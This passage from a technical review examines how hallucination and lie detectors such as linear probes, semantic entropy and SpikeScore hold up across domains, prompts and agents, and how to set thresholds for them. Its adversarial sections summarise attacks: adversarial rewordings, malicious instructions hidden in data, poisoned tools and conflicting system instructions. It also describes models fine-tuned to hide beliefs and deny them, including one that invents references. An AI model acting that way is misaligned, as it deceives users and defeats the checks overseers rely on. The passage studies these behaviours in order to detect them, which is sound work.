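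Detectors lose less performance when the change of subject is smaller. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven datasets. Probes trained on one of three sets of general factual questions also worked on the other two, but not on biology questions or mathematics. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about entities and on conversational questions scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on the target data. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend on the base rate, so this loss isn't directly comparable with a drop in AUROC.

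### Task type

The results on MATH are the best evidence that a probe can carry over to a different task. Mathematics solutions contain few names or dates to check, yet Obeso's linear probes scored about as well on them as on LongFact, but semantic entropy did slightly better than the probes on the 8-billion-parameter model. Rating each solution by its highest-scoring token tends to give longer solutions higher ratings, and harder problems often need longer solutions, so ranking by length would be a useful baseline.

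Dubanowska and colleagues got much worse results on document-based tasks. They tested detectors on RAGTruth and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. On Llama 2 7B, a linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD, compared with 0.686 for one trained on SQuAD. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth. ReDeEP scored only 0.516 on SQuAD even with settings tuned for SQuAD, so settings tuned on another dataset could hardly lower its score.

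The linear probes may have ranked answers better than these figures suggest. Their published AUROC usually matches their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on false answers and on correct ones. This would happen if Dubanowska's team calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A probe that flags nearly every answer would then get about 0.5, however well its scores ranked them. SAPLMA's AUROC does seem to come from scores. On SQuAD it was only 0.552, so SAPLMA ranked the answers poorly as well as flagging all of them.

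The same team also trained detectors on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested them on another. SAPLMA averaged 0.56 when trained and tested on the same task and 0.55 when the tasks differed. This is weak evidence about transfer, because SAPLMA detected so little even on the task it was trained on.

A broader comparison comes from Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*. They trained detectors on one of six datasets and tested them on the other five, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and mathematics. The table shows the range of average AUROC across four models:

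| Detector | Average AUROC on the other datasets |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probes | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy from sampled answers | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Semantic entropy needs no training data, and it beat both ordinary probes. A developer whose only labelled data comes from a very different task may therefore do better without a trained probe. The ranking of the two probes also conflicts with Kossen's results, in which probes trained on semantic entropy carried over better than probes trained on correctness.

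SpikeScore is Deng's own method. It continues the conversation with follow-up questions until there are 20 replies, and gives each reply a SAPLMA score Sₖ. It then measures the sharpest spike in the sequence:

SpikeScore = max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 change by 0.7 and then by −0.6, and these two changes differ by 1.3. For scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, the changes differ by 0.05. Adding the same amount to every score leaves this difference unchanged, which may help when a new domain raises or lowers all the scores. The method needs 19 extra replies for each answer, more than the ten samples that semantic entropy often uses.

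### Text from another model

A probe can check another model's text if the model the probe was trained on processes that text first, as the observer models did in Rathmayr and colleagues' work. Obeso's team tried this with five models, using probes with adapters. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on text from the probe's own model.

When a probe checks text written by another model, it can't detect the writer's uncertainty, because it never sees the writer's hidden states. It probably responds to details that are unfamiliar or implausible to the model reading the text. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise some of a larger model's true statements. A small model checking a much stronger one could therefore wrongly flag many obscure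 but correct details.

A developer who replaces a model can also train a new probe on the old labelled text. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, a probe trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers. This could save most of the cost of labelling new answers.

Rathmayr's team tested the effect of leaving one of RAGTruth's six writing models out of the training data. Because all six answered the same prompts, the team also ran a version in which none of the test prompts appeared in training. Leaving out a model lowered the AUROC by 0.003 on average and changed it by less than 0.02 for any one model. All six models date from 2023, so the result may not hold for newer models that make fewer or different mistakes.

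### Why the results disagree

The breadth of the training data explains part of the disagreement. Obeso trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers covering a wide range of subjects, while Deng and Vaddi trained on one dataset at a time. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA failed on other datasets, and argued for training on many. Using more than about 800 examples from each dataset brought no significant gain.

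One explanation, from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), is that hidden states contain both general and domain-specific signals of truth, and a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them. Ying's team tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but performed close to chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data worked on all of it. Another model had written most of the statements as ready-made pairs, so the good transfer between the five types may not extend to a model's own errors.

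The successful joint probe had also been trained on examples from every domain on which it was tested. When Azizian's team trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially. When they included the seventh dataset in training, the probe performed close to one trained on that dataset alone. Broad training therefore seems to help most when it includes data similar to the target. This fits with what Yax's team found, that their probes tracked accuracy mainly near the training data.

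The two teams disagree about what the probes' weights show. Azizian and colleagues found that probes for different tasks mostly had weights pointing in very different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, and concluded that the tasks don't share a truth signal. Ying and colleagues object that most directions in a hidden state hardly vary, so differences between probes along them barely affect the scores. They account for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

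cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and the result is the correlation between their scores on the same test data. Suppose a hidden state has two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the weights are a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10). The correlation is +0.98 because the probes differ only in how they weight the second number, which barely varies. The ordinary cosine similarity ignores these variances and is −0.98, which wrongly suggests that the probes give nearly opposite scores.

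This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well Ying's probes transferred to other domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A difference between two probes' weights is therefore only weak evidence that they don't share a signal. The measure can't replace a transfer test, though, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on the target domain.

The kind of error a detector is trained to find also matters. Obeso's probes learned to find factually false details, whereas RAGTruth's labels mark departures from a source. In one example, the source data lists a restaurant as having no WiFi, but the model's description says it offers free WiFi. Free WiFi is ordinary for a restaurant, so a probe that responds to unfamiliar details is unlikely to flag it. RAGTruth also labels some true details as hallucinations because the source doesn't support them, which could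 teach a probe something unhelpful for checking facts.

Tasks with the same name can differ between datasets. Rathmayr's probes were trained on RAGTruth, which includes summaries, but they scored only 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval's summaries, compared with 0.837 to 0.943 on its question answering. HaluEval's errors were made up deliberately, so these scores may not apply to natural errors.

Labels can make transfer look better or worse than it is. The same model labelled both LongFact and HealthBench, so if it tends to reject obscure but true details, a probe that learns to reject them too will score well on both. A detector trained on RAGTruth may score worse on SQuAD because the definition of an error changes. Dubanowska's team had Llama 3 70B label the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers.

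Random labelling mistakes are a less likely explanation for scores near 0.5. If half of the answers were wrong and 10% of the labels were flipped at random, a perfect detector would still score 0.90. The probe trained on SQuAD's labels scored 0.686, which also shows that those labels were at least partly predictable.

### Designing a held-out test

A good test changes one thing at a time. The company in the opening example could first have the original model answer medical questions, keeping the answer length and labeling method the same as for trivia. It could then allow longer answers, and finally switch to the new model. If the detector's score drops at the first step, the change of subject is probably responsible. Testing only the final combination would show whether the detector works there, but not what to fix.

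To test a detector on a new subject, the company should leave that whole subject out of training, not just a random sample of its questions. It should also choose the layer, the penalty on large weights and the threshold before looking at results on the new data. This applies even to methods that don't train a probe, such as ReDeEP, which still has settings to tune. On the document-based dataset Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly itself, but 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth, another document-based dataset.

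Two comparisons help interpret a probe's score on a new domain. A probe trained on that domain shows how much detection is possible there with the same labels. A method that needs no training, such as token probabilities, shows whether the transferred probe adds anything. An AUROC of 0.65 for the transferred probe is good if the probe trained on the new domain scores 0.67 and token probabilities score 0.55, but poor if the trained probe scores 0.90 and token probabilities score 0.70.

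A detector can fail on a new domain because it no longer ranks false answers above correct ones, or because it still ranks them well but the old threshold no longer separates them. Suppose a detector gives correct trivia answers a score of 0.2 and false ones 0.6, but gives correct medical answers 0.7 and false ones 0.9. Its AUROC is 1 in each domain. At a threshold of 0.5, it makes no mistakes on trivia but flags every medical answer, including the correct ones.

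Combining the two domains in equal numbers would lower the AUROC to 0.75, because correct medical answers score higher than false trivia answers. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a real example in which two detection scores ranked answers well within most of the domains tested, but had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.60 on all the domains together. Normalising the scores to reduce the differences between domains improved detection. On RAGTruth, combining tasks raised the AUROC, so a pooled AUROC can be misleadingly high or low.

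A change in base rate can change a detector's F1 even if its scores don't shift. Rathmayr's best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all RAGTruth responses, of which 35% contained a hallucination. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where the rate was about 10%, its F1 was only 0.40, although its AUROC was still 0.81 to 0.82. As an illustration, a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 14% would give an F1 of 0.76 at the 35% base rate but about 0.50 for GPT-4, because there are fewer hallucinations to find. Base rates could therefore explain much of the drop, though not all of it.

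The differences can be even larger between subjects. In *HalluScan*, 93% of the answers to scientific questions were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of the answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds chosen on domains with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains, but 0.06 on commonsense questions. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones, so these scores reflect the base rates more than the quality of the detectors.

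To tell these failures apart, a test should report the AUROC within the new domain, along with the recall, false positive rate and precision at the old threshold:

| AUROC in the new domain | At the old threshold | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Any result | The detector no longer ranks answers usefully | Train on labelled examples from the new domain |
| Still high | Recall and false positive rate both rise or both fall sharply | The scores have shifted | Choose a new threshold using labelled answers from the new domain |
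| Still high | Recall and false positive rate stay about the same, but precision falls | Hallucinations are rarer | Raise the threshold, or accept more false alarms for each error found |

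## Testing a detector under adversarial prompts

A prompt can make the model give more wrong answers without changing how well the detector identifies them. It can also change the detector's scores so that false answers no longer stand out. The first problem calls for a better model or a stricter threshold, and the second for a different detector. Studies of "adversarial" prompts often measure only one of these problems, and many of the prompts they use are not malicious.

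### Rewordings that cause more errors

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) took questions about a supplied document and searched for rewordings that led a model to give answers unfaithful to that document. They left the document unchanged and, to keep the meaning of each question the same, used a language model to judge whether the rewording and the original implied each other.

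On the FaithEval dataset, the share of answers that were faithful to the document fell from 72% to 22% for GPT-5-mini and from 92% to 38% for GPT-5-chat. But FaithEval's documents are designed to contradict common knowledge, so a model that ignores the document and gives the true fact counts as hallucinating. With more ordinary documents, GPT-5-mini's share fell from 94% to 72% on financial questions and from 100% to 76% on general ones.

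These are worst cases, because the search kept the most damaging rewording it found. In nearly a quarter of the successful attacks on commercial models, the model refused, hedged or said that it lacked information, so it failed to answer but didn't say anything false. The samples are also small. The paper gives 100 examples per dataset, but every accuracy it reports for the commercial models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50. Even with samples this small, the drop on FaithEval is too large to be chance. Two people checked 150 examples and mostly agreed with the automatic judge, though they agreed with it more on hallucinations than on whether a rewording had kept the meaning.

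Sharma's team tested models, not detectors. Still, their figures show what can happen to a system whose detector is completely unaffected. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% with both the original and the reworded questions. If every unfaithful answer counts as wrong, GPT-5-mini's results on FaithEval would give the following for 1,000 answers:

| | Original questions | Reworded questions |
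|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 280 | 780 |
| Wrong answers missed | 56 | 156 |
| Precision | 76% | 97% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 8% | 44% |

The detector's precision rises, but almost half of the answers it doesn't flag are now wrong. Reporting only its AUROC, recall or precision would leave out this error rate.

### Probes across ordinary changes of prompt

The example assumes that a detector scores errors the same way whatever the prompt. Simhi and colleagues tested this assumption in *HACK*, using four settings of prompts that turned some of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. One told the model to be truthful, and another used personas, such as a hesitant user who apologises for asking. A third described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Bob, the weaker student, has to answer and needs only half marks to pass. This prompt also contained deliberate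 typing errors. The fourth used realistic requests.

The pressure to do badly had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B got 6.2% of these trivia questions wrong in the Alice and Bob setting, compared with 5.2% for the realistic requests and 5.3% when told to be truthful. On Natural Questions, a harder set, the error rates were 13.9%, 10.6% and 11.9%, respectively.

Of the questions that a model got wrong in at least one of two settings, it got only 29% to 47% wrong in both. Even so, a linear probe trained in one setting worked almost as well in the others. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the probe's performance always dropped by less than 5%, and results were similar for the other models and questions.

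This is good evidence that a probe doesn't need retraining for every change of wording, but weaker evidence about hostile prompts, because Simhi's team deliberately avoided manipulative ones. All four settings also drew on the same pool of short trivia questions. A probe tested in a new setting may therefore have been trained on some of the same questions, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

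### Personas that move the probe

A persona can be a harder test for a probe when it includes false beliefs. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Given a set of falsehoods believed at that time, the models answered that 3% to 6% were true without the persona and 41% to 89% with it.

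These percentages describe the models' answers, but the persona also shifted the readings of truth probes towards "true". The models made more false statements, and the probes became less likely to flag them. The readings of a probe at the position of the answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, so such a probe can hardly serve as an independent check on the answer.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the shift but less sure of the mechanism, partly because removing the truth directions had little effect on the models' answers. The tests also cover only linear probes.

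In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a much smaller effect. They gave 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B and collected false statements that each character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

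Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the average reading for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. The model almost always spoke in character, but a threshold at the midpoint of the scale would still have classified the average false belief as false. A more thorough method of character training raised the reading by 0.12.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly in many other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. This kind of training produced the largest change, raising the detector's readings by 0.28 for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities.

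Both studies found that a persona shifts readings in favour of the character's beliefs, but they disagree about the size of the shift. In Sturgeon's study, which set personas through a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), readings fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This was true of all 15 personas. The position of the probe may explain some of the disagreement. Sturgeon's probes read the end of a statement in the user's message, whereas some of Ghosh's read the point where the model was about to answer in character.

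A follow-up question can help where a probe is ambiguous. When Sturgeon and colleagues replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model fine-tuned as Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether and said the subject was beyond its competence. Models fine-tuned as characters defended only 14% of such claims, compared with 56% of the false claims tested on the model with emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported a similar difference on its Alignment Science Blog. When challenged, models abandoned false facts supplied in a prompt but kept those they had learned in training. If a model backs down, that is therefore some evidence that it was playing a part, though its refusal to back down is not evidence that a claim is true.

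Even a change in a prompt's format can make a detector less reliable. Sturgeon's team trained their probes on plain text and then used them on text in a chat format. In the deeper layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the probes still ranked true statements above false ones, but all the scores had shifted up or down together, so a threshold chosen on plain text would no longer work. In the shallower layers, the probes ranked statements no better than chance.

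Probes for other properties may have the same weakness. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that this affects how well probes work.

### Conflicting instructions and tool calls

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested linear probes on agents, which are models that use software tools to act, for example to make a bank transfer or book a trip. They counted a step as an error if the agent's tool call did not match a reference call. They trained the probes only on ordinary tasks, then tested them on different tasks under four conditions.

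The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5 14B. Token entropy is an average over the tool call, and the last column uses disagreement between four sampled calls:

| Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Disagreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Conflicting system instructions | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
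| Poisoned tools | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.673 |

Conflicting system instructions made the probe useless, while token entropy worked as well as before. The other two attacks did not harm the probe. An average over all four conditions would have hidden this failure.

One possible reason is that the probe used the last token of the prompt, before the agent began its call, while token entropy was computed from the call itself. The probe's input may therefore have reflected the conflicting instructions more than the coming action. Bhandari and Lingthep did not identify the cause, but applying a probe to the call's tokens would be a simple way to test this explanation.

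The researchers compared the probe with the simpler signals 72 times across three models. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found only six significant differences, all for this model under conflicting system instructions. The same condition lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.05 and 0.08 on the other two models. The test used 309 steps from at most 96 tasks, and steps from the same task are likely to resemble each other. The score of 0.431 may therefore be no different from guessing and isn't good evidence that the probe ranked actions backwards.

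The probe was also weak. It used the last layer and the default penalty on large weights, and had only about 1,000 training examples across the three models. It already performed worse than token entropy on ordinary tasks. A better probe might have withstood the adversarial prompts, but nothing in the study shows that it would.

Token entropy also could not detect missing tool calls, because they left no tokens to measure. The agent failed to make a needed call in 311 of the 4,147 steps, and the comparison leaves out all of these errors. Bhandari and Lingthep warn against applying their results to false statements in ordinary text, since a wrong tool call is a different kind of mistake.

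### Lies and honest errors

A prompt can also instruct a model to lie, which means stating something it believes to be false. Suppose a footballer was born in 2001 and a model writes 2002. If the model has stored the correct year but is following instructions to mislead the user, it is lying. If it has stored 2002, or has no stored year and is guessing, it is making an honest error.

Lies and honest errors call for different detectors. A model that lies may be certain of both the correct answer and what to write instead, so a measure of uncertainty may miss the lie. In an honest error, the model has no contrary belief for a lie detector to find. A detector's success at catching one is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the other.

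In June 2026, Cooney and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published the most thorough test of lie detectors. They first tested prompted lies, using trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked these questions again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detector performance of 0.41 to 0.71.

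They then fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide various behaviours, which produced 13 models in all. They trained one kind to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. On questions like this, which tested whether the belief went beyond the training examples, the gender models based on the newer Qwen acted on the belief 78% of the time.

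The table gives median results for the three detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
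| Probabilities of yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of this collapse comes from the thresholds, which Cooney's team set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers. On the trained models, the probe averaged over the answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked many lies above honest answers. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. This is still well below 0.85, so a new threshold would not solve the problem.

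To help separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the subject, the team gave models that had not been fine-tuned a prompt describing the secret about the user's gender. The probe averaged over the answer and the detector based on unrelated questions also did badly in this test, so they probably don't suit this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

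The fourth detector was another language model that read the subject's written reasoning. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model whose written reasoning did not reveal its belief would be much harder to catch this way.

In one of the hidden behaviours, the model invents academic references in answers about AI safety, which looks exactly like hallucination to a reader. Cooney's team tested the detectors on the model's denials that it did this, not on the references, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector would flag an invented reference, or whether it would score a deliberate invention differently from a guess.

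The team also found that an earlier study had set its threshold incorrectly. That study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73%. Recall at a very low false positive rate depends heavily on the threshold, so claims about it are worth checking on new answers.

Cooney's team did not train any model to evade the detectors, and deliberate optimisation against a detector would probably lower its scores further.

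### What a claim of robustness should include

A developer who claims that a detector is robust should ask the model the same questions under an ordinary prompt and under each adversarial one. Some should be questions the model normally answers correctly, because new errors on these are likely to come from the adversarial prompt. Others should be questions it normally gets wrong, to show whether the detector misses errors under the adversarial prompt that it caught under the ordinary one.

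The developer can test the detector separately by placing the same answer, say "born in 2002", after both prompts and comparing the scores. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the prompt has affected the detector directly, since the answer has not changed. For a probe that reads the end of the prompt, the developer can instead compare scores only on questions that get the same answer under both prompts.

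The test prompts should match the claim made about the detector. A claim that it is robust to rewording should be tested on both typical rewordings and the worst ones that a search can find. If a product lets users assign roles, the tests should include personas with false beliefs. Tests for an agent should include conflicting system instructions and malicious text in the data it reads. A claim about deception also requires tests on models trained to hide something, with evidence of what those models believe, because prompted lies are easier to catch. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should repeat the tests afterwards.

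The developer should choose the threshold on ordinary prompts, then report the same measures for each kind of prompt as for a new domain, along with the model's error rate. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong is also worth reporting, because it reflects both the model's errors and the detector's. Token entropy is a useful comparison because it kept working where the tool-call probe failed.

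If a persona raises the model's error rate, a detector can get a high AUROC on the pooled prompts just by recognising the persona. The same kind of shortcut inflated scores on RAGTruth.

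## Choosing a threshold and acting on a warning

A developer who uses a detector in a product has to choose the score at which the system issues a warning, and what the system then does. AUROC isn't enough to make either choice, because both depend on how common errors are and how much harm each one does.

### How many warnings are right

The best detector from Obeso and colleagues, a probe with adapters on Llama 3.3 70B, caught 72% of the false entities on LongFact at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Suppose a developer uses that threshold on 1,000 named entities, of which 100 are false. The detector flags 72 false entities and 90 true ones, so 44% of its warnings are right. At other base rates, the same detector gives:

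| Base rate | False entities flagged | True entities flagged | Precision | Errors left among unflagged entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 216 | 70 | 76% | 84 of 714 (12%) |
| 10% | 72 | 90 | 44% | 28 of 838 (3.3%) |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 13% | 6 of 888 (0.6%) |

Precision can be calculated more quickly from the odds that an entity is false. A warning multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 7.2 here. At a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) to 0.8, which is a precision of 44%. To reach 44% at a base rate of 2%, the detector would have to flag fewer than 2% of the true entities and still catch 72% of the false ones.

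A detector's warnings therefore become less reliable when the model improves, even if its AUROC stays the same. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. If the detector above worked equally well on whole answers from both models, its precision would fall from 50% to 24%.

Those two rates are an unreliable basis for choosing a threshold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed them to 9.4% and 2% within hours of publishing them, then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. If Astra's true rate were 2%, the precision would be 13% instead of 24%.

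OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on these conversations, but OpenAI expects error rates on them to be much higher than in normal use. A developer who needs to know how often a product makes factual errors should have people check a random sample of that product's own answers.

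### What a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule starts from a confidence level and works out the penalty for a mistake. A developer choosing a threshold can use the rule in reverse. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and withholding an answer scores zero. An answer with probability q of being wrong then earns (1 − q) − cq points on average, so the system should withhold it when

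q > 1 / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake loses one point, 0.25 if it loses three and 0.1 if it loses nine.

The penalty for an error can differ between subjects within one product. In one of Obeso's examples, a treatment plan for a new mother with acute mania, Llama 3.3 70B gave too low a dose of lithium and overstated the drug's safety during breastfeeding. The team call these errors potentially life-threatening. A wrong date in a trivia answer does far less harm, so medical questions should have a stricter threshold.

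The formula also shows when removing everything a detector flags is worthwhile. In the example with a 10% base rate, doing so removes 72 errors and 90 true details, which is worthwhile if an error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a true detail does good. This break-even ratio is 0.32 at a base rate of 30% and 6.8 at 2%.

The rule needs q to be a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their probes' scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.07 to 0.09 on average across all RAGTruth responses, about 35% of which contain a hallucination. On single tasks, the gap was as large as 0.12. If the base rate changes from b₁ to b₂ and nothing else does, a developer can correct a calibrated score through its odds, q/(1 − q):

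new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] ÷ [b₁ / (1 − b₁)]

For example, if the base rate falls from 35% to 10%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 17%. With a penalty of one point, the threshold on the original score should then rise from 0.5 to 0.83. If the scores have also shifted, the simplest method is to try each threshold on newly labelled answers and keep the one that earns the most points.

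### Withholding answers on SimpleQA

Obeso's team tested abstention on SimpleQA's short factual questions. They used probes with adapters, trained with the KL penalty that keeps the model's text close to the original. The system checked the probe's score at every token as the model wrote. If any score passed the threshold, the system stopped the model and answered "I don't know".

Without the filter, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Converting the published percentages into answers per 1,000 questions shows what each model gained and lost:

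| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212, 96 | 549, 95 | 55% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20, 11 | 81, 11 | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55, 29 | 240, 47 | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54, 21 | 544, 71 | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44, 13 | 750, 99 | 71% | 87% |

The filter removed most of the wrong answers from every model, but it also removed about half or more of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production, because users expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate.

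Whether the filter is worth using depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, it removed 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones per 1,000 questions, so it improves the score if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.26 points. At a penalty of one point, the score rises from −336 to about 2. At three points, it rises from −1,434 to −188, which is still worse than the 0 a system would score by refusing every question. A threshold of 0.5 therefore only makes sense here for penalties between about 0.26 and 1. Higher penalties need a stricter threshold, which would leave fewer answers.

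The probe's false positive rate was 55% in this test, compared with 10% in the LongFact example. The difference is partly due to the threshold, which was chosen in the LongFact example to flag exactly 10% of true entities. SimpleQA may also be harder, because it includes borderline questions of the kind the team left out of its TriviaQA test. When the model guesses on such questions, its hidden states are probably similar whether the guess is right or wrong.

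Withholding a whole answer is a worse idea for long answers than for short ones. If an answer contains 20 true entities and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%, assuming the flags are independent. A system that stopped at the first warning would rarely finish a page, even if everything on it were true.

### Hedging and marking

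Hedging keeps the information while warning the reader to be careful with it. It suits answers that are useful even if uncertain, such as a probable date. The wording should fit the precision of the warnings. If 2% of details are false, a flagged detail is still 87% likely to be true, so it should be described as "worth checking" rather than "probably wrong".

A hedge also has to be next to the claim it qualifies. Obeso's team asked Llama 3.1 8B for evidence that collagen helps arthritic knees, and it listed several studies with full references. A version with adapters, trained under a weak penalty, still reported a positive result from a 2019 study, but wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find the study. A reader who stopped before the references would have taken the result as fact. Although this hedge came from the altered weights rather than a warning, a system that adds caveats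 at the end of an answer would have the same problem.

Marking a passage leaves the text unchanged and lets the reader decide what to check. In one of Obeso's examples, yellow highlights on a legal answer grow stronger as the probe's score rises, and scores below 0.4 get no highlight. The highlights cover an invented detail about a man's home in San Diego as well as names and dates.

Low precision matters less for marking details than for withholding them. In the example with a 2% base rate, a reader who checks the flagged entities finds one error in every eight, compared with one in 50 when checking at random. The warnings are therefore useful for deciding what to check, even though they aren't accurate enough to justify deleting 98 true details. But because seven of every eight warnings are false alarms, readers may get used to them and stop checking, and Obeso's examples can't show whether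 they would.

Some errors have no obvious word to mark. If an answer names two real companies but says the wrong one bought the other, each name is correct by itself. Obeso and colleagues list such relational errors as a main limitation of their approach, although their labelling sometimes covers a whole phrase when no single entity is wrong.

### Searching and second checks

A web search can settle whether a flagged statement is true and may also find the right answer, but it is slow and expensive. When Obeso's team labelled their training data using Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, each answer took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.70. Few users would wait that long for every reply.

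A probe can reduce the number of searches by flagging which entities to look up. At a base rate of 10%, the detector from the first example flags 162 of 1,000 entities, so searching only for those would avoid 84% of the lookups. Searching for every entity in any answer with a warning would avoid almost none, because 97% of answers with 20 entities would contain at least one flag.

The search would also correct many false alarms. At the error rates from the team's audit with planted errors, the labelling model would confirm all 72 flagged errors and wrongly reject 14 of the 90 flagged entities that are true, raising precision from 44% to 84%. This estimate is optimistic because real errors are harder to look up than errors planted in Wikipedia text. The probe also learned from this model's labels, so some of its false alarms are probably true details that the model would wrongly reject again.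 A different checker would be more likely to recognize them as true.

The penalty formula extends to this choice. Suppose a check costs k points and reveals for certain whether an answer is right, so that the system gives right answers and withholds wrong ones. Its average value is (1 − q) − k. Checking is better than simply answering when q is above k/c, and better than withholding when q is below 1 − k. With a penalty of three points and a check that costs 0.2, the system should:

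- answer directly if q is below 0.07
- check if q is between 0.07 and 0.8
- withhold the answer if q is above 0.8

Without the check, the system would have to withhold every statement with q above 0.25. If the search also supplies the right answer when the model was wrong, checking is worth 1 − k for any q, so it is better than withholding when k is less than 1. The system can also ask the model to rewrite a flagged statement, but the new version then needs checking.

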